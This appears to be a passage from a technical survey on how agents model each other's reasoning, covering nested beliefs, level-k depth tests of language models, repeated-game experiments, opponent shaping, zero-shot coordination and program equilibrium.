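Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this with a planner that treats B as noise, with a fixed 10 per cent chance of opening each door in every round. In a three-round game where A starts with no information about B's beliefs, the I-POMDP predicts after one growl that B will listen next with a probability of about 97 per cent. With two or more rounds, A's expected payoff is higher than under the noise model. A also learns to use creaks, since after hearing one it can discard its earlier growls and start again. Because A already knows everything about B except its beliefs, the comparison measures the value of a correct model, not how A would do against an agent that reasons in some other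 way.

B's beliefs may include beliefs about A, which brings back the regress, so the I-POMDP limits the nesting to a chosen level $l$. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents and simple models, and so on. As with the belief hierarchies in the previous section, having $M$ models at each level requires solving on the order of $M^l$ problems, and here each one is a POMDP. Solving even one POMDP over a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. With no limit on the number of rounds, no algorithm solves every case.

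Just storing the beliefs can also be a problem. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) points out that beliefs nested two or more deep may have no finite description, so a program has to restrict them or work with samples.

### A cheaper framework

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, avoid most of this cost. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others want and believe.) Everyone can see the physical state, so the main thing A has to estimate about B is how deeply it reasons. The levels follow the Poisson distribution of the cognitive hierarchy, but A treats the average level as unknown and learns it. A starts with a prior that has two parameters, $c$ and $d$, and a mean of $c/d$. After $m$ rounds in which B played at levels $k_1, \dots, k_m$, the estimate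 becomes

$$\tau = \frac{c + k_1 + \dots + k_m}{d + m}.$$

With $c = 3$ and $d = 2$, A's estimate starts at 1.5. If B then plays at levels 1, 2, 2 and 3, the estimate rises to $11/6$, or about 1.83.

To reach level $K$, A solves a number of ordinary planning problems proportional to $K$, whereas the number for an I-POMDP grows exponentially with depth. In the simpler version, each level responds only to the one below, and A solves these problems only once. In the other version, each level responds to a mixture of lower levels, and A has to solve them again whenever its estimate changes. Finding the exact best response to a mixture would require solving a POMDP, so Zhu and colleagues approximate it by calculating each action's value against each level separately and averaging the results. This in effect assumes that A will know B's level from the next round on, so A sees no value in an action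 that would only help it learn B's level.

The Poisson distribution also suits a population of players better than a single opponent who always reasons at the same level. If B plays at level 2 for a thousand rounds, A's estimate settles near 2, but a Poisson distribution with that average gives level 2 a probability of only 27 per cent (40 per cent if A rules out deeper levels). Zhu and colleagues left experiments for later work, so nobody yet knows how much these simplifications matter in practice. The update also assumes that A can tell B's level from B's move, which isn't possible in many games.

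### Measuring depth in language models

Suppose two agents have to divide a pool of items, and get nothing if they ask for more than there is. If level 0 asks for a certain bundle, level 1 asks for everything else, and level 2 asks for the original bundle again. An observer can't tell level 0 from level 2. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, argue that a test of depth needs a game in which every level up to some maximum leads to a different action. They built four:

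| Game | Rules | Moves at levels 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12; both players pay their bids, and a tie is worth 6 to each | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and get it if the demands total 20 or less; otherwise the lower demand gets 80 per cent and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, … 11, 9 |
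| Ring 11–20 | Five players choose 1 to 20, with a bonus of 10 for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for exactly 7 more than the right | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, 20 |

The ring game also prevents a shortcut that works in the other three games, where a model can find almost every move by extending the pattern of the first two moves. In the ring game, subtracting 3 each time gives the wrong move at level 4. The level-10 move is the same as the level-0 move, so Zhang and Sarkar left level 10 out of their ring results.

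The experimenters tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers required depths of 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out the rest. The experimenters drew these moves from a noisy best response, with the probability of each move proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is its payoff rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They set $\lambda$ to 1, 3 or 10, with 10 giving the clearest record. An opponent at level 0 moved at random.

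Each cell below gives the percentage of exactly correct moves, first with the level described and then with only the 30 moves at $\lambda = 10$:

| Model | Modified 11–20 | Auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
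| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt stated the level, three of the models did well even in the ring game, so they weren't just extending a simple pattern. Sonnet's moves were within one level of the correct move in at least 91 per cent of trials in every game. Its written reasoning contained correct best responses but, beyond depth 4, tended to stop one step early. The prompts described levels 0 to 3 in words and gave higher levels by number, so the change in wording may have caused this rather than the greater depth. All four models nearly always chose actions that matched their written beliefs about the opponent.

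The results from past moves are harder to interpret. Zhang and Sarkar counted a move as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's intended action. But an opponent that often strays from that action calls for a different reply. In the Nash demand game, a level-4 opponent intends to demand 16, so 15 is scored as correct. At $\lambda = 10$, however, the opponent demands 16 less than half the time and usually demands less when it strays. Under the game's payoffs, demanding 15 earns about 5.6 on average, while demanding 12 earns about 8.9. A model that responded sensibly to the opponent's past moves would therefore be scored as three levels off.

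The auction has the same problem on a smaller scale. Against a level-4 opponent, the scored bid of 5 earns about 4.0, but a bid of 6 earns about 4.9. This fits the results, in which 78 to 90 per cent of bids were within one level of the scored answer. In the modified 11–20 game at depth 10, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials when the scored answer was 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 move, but asking for 70 is certain to earn 70, while asking for 50 earns about 68 on average.

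Sensible replies to noise can't explain all of the models' choices, however. In the ring game, the scored move is the best reply to the noisy opponents at only four of the nine depths, but the models chose it in 55 to 66 per cent of trials. They must sometimes have replied to the most common past move and ignored the rest. The low scores therefore don't show that the models failed to work out the opponent's depth. A fairer test would score each reply by its payoff against the moves the opponent actually makes.

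Zhang and Sarkar also found that models were more accurate in trials where they wrote about what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet scored 40 per cent in such trials and 19 per cent in the others. But Sonnet wrote this way in only 6 per cent of trials, less often than any other model, and was still slightly more accurate overall than the rest. The higher accuracy may arise because easier trials prompt this kind of writing.

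### Playing at a fixed level

These tests measure one choice at a time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also looked at whether models revise their view of others during a game. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, across 360 combinations of prompt, output randomness and other settings.

In the first game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If a level 0 player guesses 50, a level 1 player guesses 33.3 and a level 2 player guesses 22.2. People average about 37, with guesses spread over several levels. Each model guessed only one or two different numbers. Guesses mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest model guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. That is less than one step of reasoning from 50 but two steps from 100, so its estimated depth depends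 on the assumed starting point.

The second game had ten rounds. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and could put some in a shared pot, which paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the group gained. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round at every model size. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally didn't contribute less when told that the current round was the last.

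Teo concludes that the models pick a level to suit the general kind of game and keep to it, without revising their beliefs about the other players. Contributions didn't drop in the last round, which is good evidence that these models don't reason backwards from the end. The steady contributions are weaker evidence that the models don't revise their beliefs, because each model played with copies of itself. If every player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what the others gave on average, and they all start at 10, they stay at 10 even though each is responding to the others. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it responded about as strongly as people do. A better test would put a model in a group whose other members suddenly stop contributing.

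The results also come from one older family of models, and Teo notes that stronger models in another study did defect in the last round. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo argues that memory, attention and time pressure limit how deeply people reason about each other, while a reasoning model's depth depends on how much computing it can use, the length of text it can handle and its training data. If that is right, depth measured in people is a poor guide to a model's depth, which may also change when the model gets more computing time.

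### Choosing a depth

An agent does best by reasoning one step further than the agent it faces. Against the Tel Aviv students, asking for 17 shekels would have earned 23 on average, asking for 16 would have earned 22.4, and asking for 15 only 16.2. The equilibrium strategy would have earned about 20.3, barely more than the 20 that anyone can get for certain by asking for 20.

Misjudging an opponent's depth of reasoning can do much more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose A and B play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and B plays grim trigger but always defects in the last two rounds. A's best plan is to cooperate for seven rounds and then defect, which earns 17. If A sets B's depth too low and expects it to cooperate to the end, A defects only in round ten, or once B has defected, and earns 15. If A sets B's depth too high and assumes that B has reasoned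 all the way back to round one, A defects from the start and earns 3. Here A should lean towards the shallower estimate, but it should lean towards the deeper one where a deeper opponent could exploit it badly.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that reasoning about each other improves coordination between language-model agents only when their depths of reasoning are aligned, so deeper reasoning doesn't necessarily help. For example, two robots might meet in a corridor where they can pass only if exactly one steps aside. A level-0 robot goes straight on, a level-1 robot steps aside, and a level-2 robot goes straight on because it expects the other to step aside. Two level-1 robots both step aside and block each other, while a level-1 and a level-2 robot can pass. The paper's agent estimates its partner's depth during the task and adjusts its own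 behaviour to fit.

A can reasonably start by assigning a probability to each of several levels B might use, based on similar agents in similar games, and picking the action that does best on average. A should then add another level and see whether the action changes. In the stag hunt, the action stops changing after level 1, so A should find out what level 0 does instead of adding more levels. In the 11–20 game, the action keeps changing, so A needs evidence about B's actual depth. If A has little evidence, it can ask for 20. Asking for 17 is better only if B is more than 15 per cent likely to ask for 18.

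## Learning a model from behaviour and testing it

An agent learns about another agent mostly by watching it. If it assumes little beforehand, it needs a long record of the other's behaviour. Starting from a short list of possibilities may reduce this to a few rounds, but the list may be wrong.

### Ways to build a model

| Method | What A needs | What A assumes about B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct B's policy | Many rounds in each kind of situation | B's behaviour is stable, and A knows what it depends on |
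| Update over a list of candidates | A few rounds in which the candidates differ | Something close to B is on the list |
| Infer B's goals | A description of B's options and their effects | B pursues its goals fairly competently |
| Train a neural network | Records of many other agents | B resembles those agents |

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has seen into an action. To reconstruct B's policy, A can sort past rounds by situation and count what B did in each situation. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, treats all rounds as the same situation, so A's forecast is how often B has taken each action. Models that distinguish more situations need much more data. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so if B's choice depends on the last five rounds, A needs data on $4^5 = 1{,}024$ situations. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* warns that predictions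 can be very unreliable if B's choices depend on something A isn't tracking. B may also change its policy. A can allow for this by giving each round 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, but then A never has more than the equivalent of ten rounds of data.

Inferring goals is more ambitious, because A can use a model of B's goals to predict what B will do in situations B has never faced. It can also take a lot of computation, because the number of explanations A has to consider can grow exponentially if B's actions could belong to many different plans.

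A neural network trained on records of other agents can learn to predict a new agent from a short history of its behaviour. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The game is equivalent to matching pennies, because the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice. The opponents were programs, so the experimenters knew the exact probability of every move. The trained model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.012 when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it did not. Further training that omitted this information from half the examples reduced the error by about a third compared with further training that always included it, though forecasts of the simplest opponent got worse.

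### What a probe costs

Suppose A and B play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 and −1 otherwise). A thinks B is equally likely to always cooperate, always defect, or play tit for tat. It also thinks that B does the opposite of what its rule prescribes in 5 per cent of rounds. After each round, A multiplies the probability of each candidate $m$ by the probability that $m$ gave to B's move, and rescales:

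$$P(m \mid b_1,\dots,b_t) \propto P(m)\prod_{s=1}^{t} P(b_s \mid m, \text{rounds before } s).$$

If A cooperates for three rounds and then defects once, its probabilities might go like this:

| What A has seen | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| B cooperates in round 1 | 48.7% | 2.6% | 48.7% |
| B cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
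| A defects in round 4, B cooperates in round 4 and defects in round 5 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

A cannot tell whether B is playing "always cooperate" or "tit for tat" while both agents keep cooperating, because the two strategies produce the same moves. To tell them apart, A has to defect or watch B interact with another agent that defects.

To find what the probe costs, leave out the slips and use the earlier discount factor of 0.9. Against tit for tat, A gets 3 when it defects and −1 in the next round, when it cooperates again and B retaliates. That comes to $3 - 0.9 = 2.1$, compared with $2 + 1.8 = 3.8$ from cooperating in both rounds, so the probe costs A 1.7. If B turns out to cooperate unconditionally, A can defect from then on. Its total from the probe onwards is $3 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 30 = 29.1$, compared with 20 from steady cooperation. The probe is therefore worthwhile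 if the probability that B always cooperates is above

$$\frac{1.7}{1.7 + 9.1} \approx 16\%.$$

All of the gain comes from exploiting B. If A wouldn't exploit an unconditional cooperator, its best plan is the same against both candidates, so it has no reason to give anything up to learn which one B is.

The calculation also depends on the strategies A left off its list. If B plays grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. A then earns about 1.3 instead of 20, because it cooperates twice more before it can tell that B isn't playing tit for tat. If A otherwise considers "always cooperate" and "tit for tat" equally likely, a chance of about one in six that B plays grim trigger is enough to make the probe a bad idea.

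A probe can also fail because the agent misreads the reply. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that included a program called Prober. Prober opens by cooperating, defecting, then cooperating, and if the other player answers the defection with one of its own, Prober defects for the rest of the match. It therefore treats tit for tat as hostile. With the payoffs used here, it would earn about 6 against tit for tat, when it could have earned 20. Successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them, and Prober lost copies in five of the six tournaments it entered.

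A program that used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of four candidates (the three above and grim trigger) did much better. It played the best response to the most likely candidate, and in one tournament it grew from 2 of the 24 places to 7. Most of its opponents were simple programs that matched or resembled one of the candidates, and the method works best against such opponents.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

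Agents with the same goal can still fail as a team if each is used to different partners. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. An example is a robot that joins an existing robot football team. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) adds the standard assumptions that the agent can't control its teammates and that the teammates are trying to collaborate.

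One common method is to keep a list of teammate types and update their probabilities, as A did above. In another, described in *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024), the agent compares what it sees now with its records of past teammates and does what worked with the most similar ones. In both methods, the agent needs some time to watch the new teammate.

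Zero-shot coordination is the harder case in which the agents must work together from the first move. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its value, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

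The usual way to train agents for such a game is self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. The two copies soon settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 and score perfectly in training. But another training run will probably settle on a different lever, and agents from the two runs will then score nothing together. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two agents that have not trained together can both identify, because nothing in the rules distinguishes the other nine from each other. If each agent picks one of those nine at random, they match with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average.

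Other-play finds this lever by changing the training objective. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the average score when the players use strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and let $\Phi$ be the set of all relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the identical levers. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, whereas other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

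The trainer gives each player a random relabelling in every practice game. A private habit such as "always pull lever 4" then stops working, because the partner's lever 4 could be any of the nine.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and have to give each other hints. Swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged, so the trainers shuffled the colours. Some agents also practised predicting whether their own cards were playable:

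| Training | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't show how badly the self-play agents do with unfamiliar partners. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play the second.

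Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. Hu and colleagues had tried training agents by level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies too, but these agents coordinated badly with partners from other runs. A possible reason can be seen in the lever game. If level 0 pulls levers at random, level 1 does equally well with any of the nine, and higher levels copy whichever one level 1 happens to choose, so separate runs can settle on different levers.

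Other-play needs someone to specify the symmetries in advance, and it doesn't remove every private convention. Agents can still agree to use any colour hint as a signal to play the fifth card, because shuffling the colours doesn't affect that convention. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 with agents from other runs.

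The method also assumes that the stranger's designers used other-play, though perhaps not the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code matter. They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network design and learning rate schedule, trained each one eight times, and kept the 11 that played well with their own training partners. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. This is good evidence that small differences in code do little harm, at least in the one game tested, but it doesn't show how the agents would do with a partner trained by another method.

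Language models can explain their conventions in words, but often don't. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on finding a route through a six-by-six maze. Each model had a map that hid about half of the cells, and the two could talk freely but had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one model had both maps. In one failure, a copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates as row then column, and the other copy read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the problem. OpenAI's o3 avoided such failures by first describing its notation completely. Having a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

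### Shaping how the other agent learns

So far, A has only tried to discover B's rule. If B is learning too, A's behaviour also affects which rule B ends up with. Taking this influence into account is called opponent shaping. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is convenient for showing how it works, because each agent's payoff is 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose B cooperates with probability $b$ in each round. A cooperates with probability $x$ if B has just cooperated, and with probability $y$ if B has just defected. Their average payoffs per round are

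$$V_A = 3b - \big(y + (x-y)b\big), \qquad V_B = 3\big(y + (x-y)b\big) - b.$$

A naive learner takes small steps in whatever direction raises its own payoff, as if the other agent's rule were fixed. B's payoff changes with $b$ at a rate of $3(x-y) - 1$, so B learns to cooperate more only if A's reward for cooperation, $x - y$, is above 1/3. But if A is also naive, it lowers $x$, because cooperating lowers its payoff if B's rule is fixed. Once $x - y$ falls below 1/3, B starts to cooperate less, and both end up defecting.

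LOLA instead evaluates A's payoff after B's next learning step, $V_A(x, y, b + \Delta b)$, where

$$\Delta b = \eta\,\big(3(x-y) - 1\big)$$

and $\eta$ is B's step size. With $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$, $b = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, a naive A thinks that raising $x$ lowers its payoff at a rate of 0.5. A shaping A calculates that it raises its payoff at a rate of 0.9, because B will learn to cooperate more. A therefore raises $x$ and keeps $y$ at zero, which takes it towards tit for tat.

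A can also use the same calculation to exploit B. If B already cooperates every round, A can lower $x$ to 0.4 and B still has a reason to continue, since $3 \times 0.4 - 1$ is positive. A then averages 2.6 per round and B only 0.2.

Opponent shaping is usually flawed because A assumes B is a naive learner, even if B is shaping A. Suppose each agent offers the other an $x$ of 0.4 and expects it to accept. Each may instead hold out for better terms, and both may get 0 while they wait. A could model B as a shaper, but B might then model A as an agent that models shapers, which leads to a regress. The problem may matter less than it seems, since Foerster and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding one more level when such agents played each other.

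The original LOLA also needs B's payoffs and internal parameters. Advantage Alignment, a simpler method from Duque and colleagues (2024), replaces the parameters with an estimate of how much each action benefits B. Roughly, A becomes more likely to take actions that help B when their dealings have gone well for A, and less likely when they have gone badly. A still has to estimate B's payoffs and assume that B learns in small steps. Today's language models mostly don't learn this way during a conversation, because their parameters are fixed and they adapt only to the text in their context.

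### How language models play repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 got 87 per cent of its maximum possible score in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but 80 per cent in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they don't, both get nothing. People often take turns choosing each other's preferred option.

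When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, it chose its own preferred option every time instead of taking turns. This earned it 50 points over ten rounds, whereas following the program's pattern would have earned 85. When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round five onwards, but it wasn't using the pattern to choose its own moves. When the experimenters had it make a prediction before each choice, it began taking turns from round five. In a test with 195 people, this prompt also made GPT-4 coordinate better with human partners and raised the people's scores in the Battle of the Sexes, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

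Akata and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, because it never cooperated again with a program that defected once and cooperated from then on. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because defecting against a partner that will cooperate anyway earned 10 points a round instead of 8 and so was the best response for a selfish player.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments to look for differences between developers' models. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models gave a reason for each of nearly 32,000 moves. With the tournament payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), the threat of future defection can sustain cooperation only if the match is at least 50 per cent likely to continue. When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent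 of moves and GPT-4o mini in 88 per cent. At 75 per cent, Gemini's rate fell to 2 per cent, in line with the theory, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 96 per cent. In another tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time after the other side had exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns strategic fingerprints. But they ran each tournament only once, with one small model from each developer at a time, so the fingerprints may belong to those models more than to their developers. Newer results support this reading. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small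 models, from 50 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose among Google's Flash models, from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent with Gemini 3. Within a few versions, these developers' small models had reversed their ranking from the 2025 tournaments.

The comparison isn't perfect, because nine of the larger models played only fixed programs, once in each condition, while the others also played each other. But hostile opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after an opponent had cooperated.

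Models also differed in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games up to round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, which Affonso thinks may show that it values cooperation for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that it played the last round like any other. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after an opponent defected. Those rates would produce 57 per cent cooperation in the final round if about 60 per cent of opponents had cooperated in round nine.

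### Predictions that agents don't use

GPT-4's failure to take turns is an example of what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the knowing-doing gap. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a way to measure it. An agent's regret is how much less it earns than the best possible response to its partner:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

The experimenters compared the agent's actual regret with the regret it would have had if it had always played the best response to its own predictions. They tested this in 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1, so playing at random had a regret of 1 per round on average.

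| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the program's move almost every time but still played about as badly as random play. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, chose well but predicted poorly when asked, so its stated predictions evidently didn't guide its choices. It also didn't play well against every partner. Against tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its regret was 4.8 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

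Asking a model for a prediction before it chooses worked for GPT-4, but it doesn't reliably help. When Riemer and colleagues gave Mixtral its own predictions, which were 92 per cent accurate, its regret was still 0.64 per round. In hide-and-seek experiments, Xie and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the opponent's strategy and next move before the choice. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points per 50-round match as hider, but by only 1.7 points as seeker, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The same kind of prompt lowered the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. The prompts in the older runs weren't fully matched, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

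Newer models also have trouble working out what an opponent believes. GPT-5.4 reported its opponents' beliefs less accurately than if it had answered 50 per cent every time. When the experimenters supplied the true beliefs in 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96 per cent of them, up from 67 per cent. This suggests that it could use the beliefs well but couldn't reliably infer them from the record of play.

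*EnactToM* (2026) tested seven leading models on tasks where agents have to act together in a simulated environment. On the hard tasks, the best model answered 63 per cent of questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 7 per cent of the tasks. Part of this gap may be unrelated to beliefs, because a long task gives an agent many more ways to fail than a single question does.

### A testing procedure

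A should first test a model of B on rounds that it didn't use to build the model. It can measure the model's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of cooperation and what happened (1 if B cooperated, 0 if not). Suppose B plays tit for tat and A defects at random in 10 per cent of rounds. A model that always forecasts a 90 per cent chance of cooperation has a Brier score of 0.09, much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. But in rounds that follow one of A's defections, B defects and the model's score is 0.81. A should therefore score each kind of situation separately, especially those in which the candidate models disagree, and compare the results with simple forecasts, such as how often B has cooperated in the past.

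If the agent being tested is a language model, it may be repeating what it has read about a famous game. One test is to change the option names, units or cover story, which shouldn't affect the choice. Akata and colleagues changed all three, and GPT-4 still failed to take turns. Another test is to change the payoffs so that the best response changes, which should affect the choice. For example, if a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 instead of 3, cooperating becomes the better choice whenever the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. A model that still defects against a steady cooperator is probably reciting the standard answer. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance of the match ending for a similar reason, but this is a weaker check because tit for tat is a well-known answer for long games of any length.

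The test also needs partners the agent didn't meet in training. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate good moves, which raised its average score as hider against one of its training opponents from −14.4 to −1.2 per match, but the trained model scored −14.7 against GPT-5.4. For agents meant to cooperate, the equivalent is a table of scores for every pairing, including partners from other training runs and other developers. An update to either agent is a reason to repeat the test, since styles can change so much between versions.

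Finally, the tester should record the agent's prediction, its action and its payoff separately. If the agent would have done badly even by following its predictions, it needs a better model of its partner. If following them would have worked but it did something else, the fault lies in how it chooses, and more data about the partner won't help. It is better to score the action by its expected payoff than by whether it matches a single correct answer. Zhang and Sarkar's test of inference from past moves relied on a single correct answer, which was its weakness. A good payoff alone doesn't show that the predictions are good. In hide-and-seek, forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent lead to the same choice, so an agent can play perfectly with badly wrong probabilities until it faces a decision where the difference matters.

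## When agents can read part of each other's programs

A record of B's past moves can't show how B would answer a move that A has never made. B's program can, if A is able to read it. Programs that read each other can also cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is otherwise always the better choice. (The payoffs here are the same as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one agent defects.)

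### Programs that recognise copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines players who each submit a program to a shared computer. The computer runs the programs, and each program can read the text of the others before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

Suppose players A and B each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so this is a program equilibrium.

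The same method can enforce many other outcomes, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't settle how the agents share the gains. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. One equilibrium therefore has B always cooperating and A cooperating half the time, which earns A 2.5 and B only 0.5. B accepts this because A's program would defect if B submitted any other program.

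Copy-checking is also very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as a new comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) expect a population of copy-checkers to split into cliques that all defect against one another. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only programs that somebody had thought of beforehand.

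### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which responds to the other program's behaviour rather than its exact text. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs as statements about numbers.

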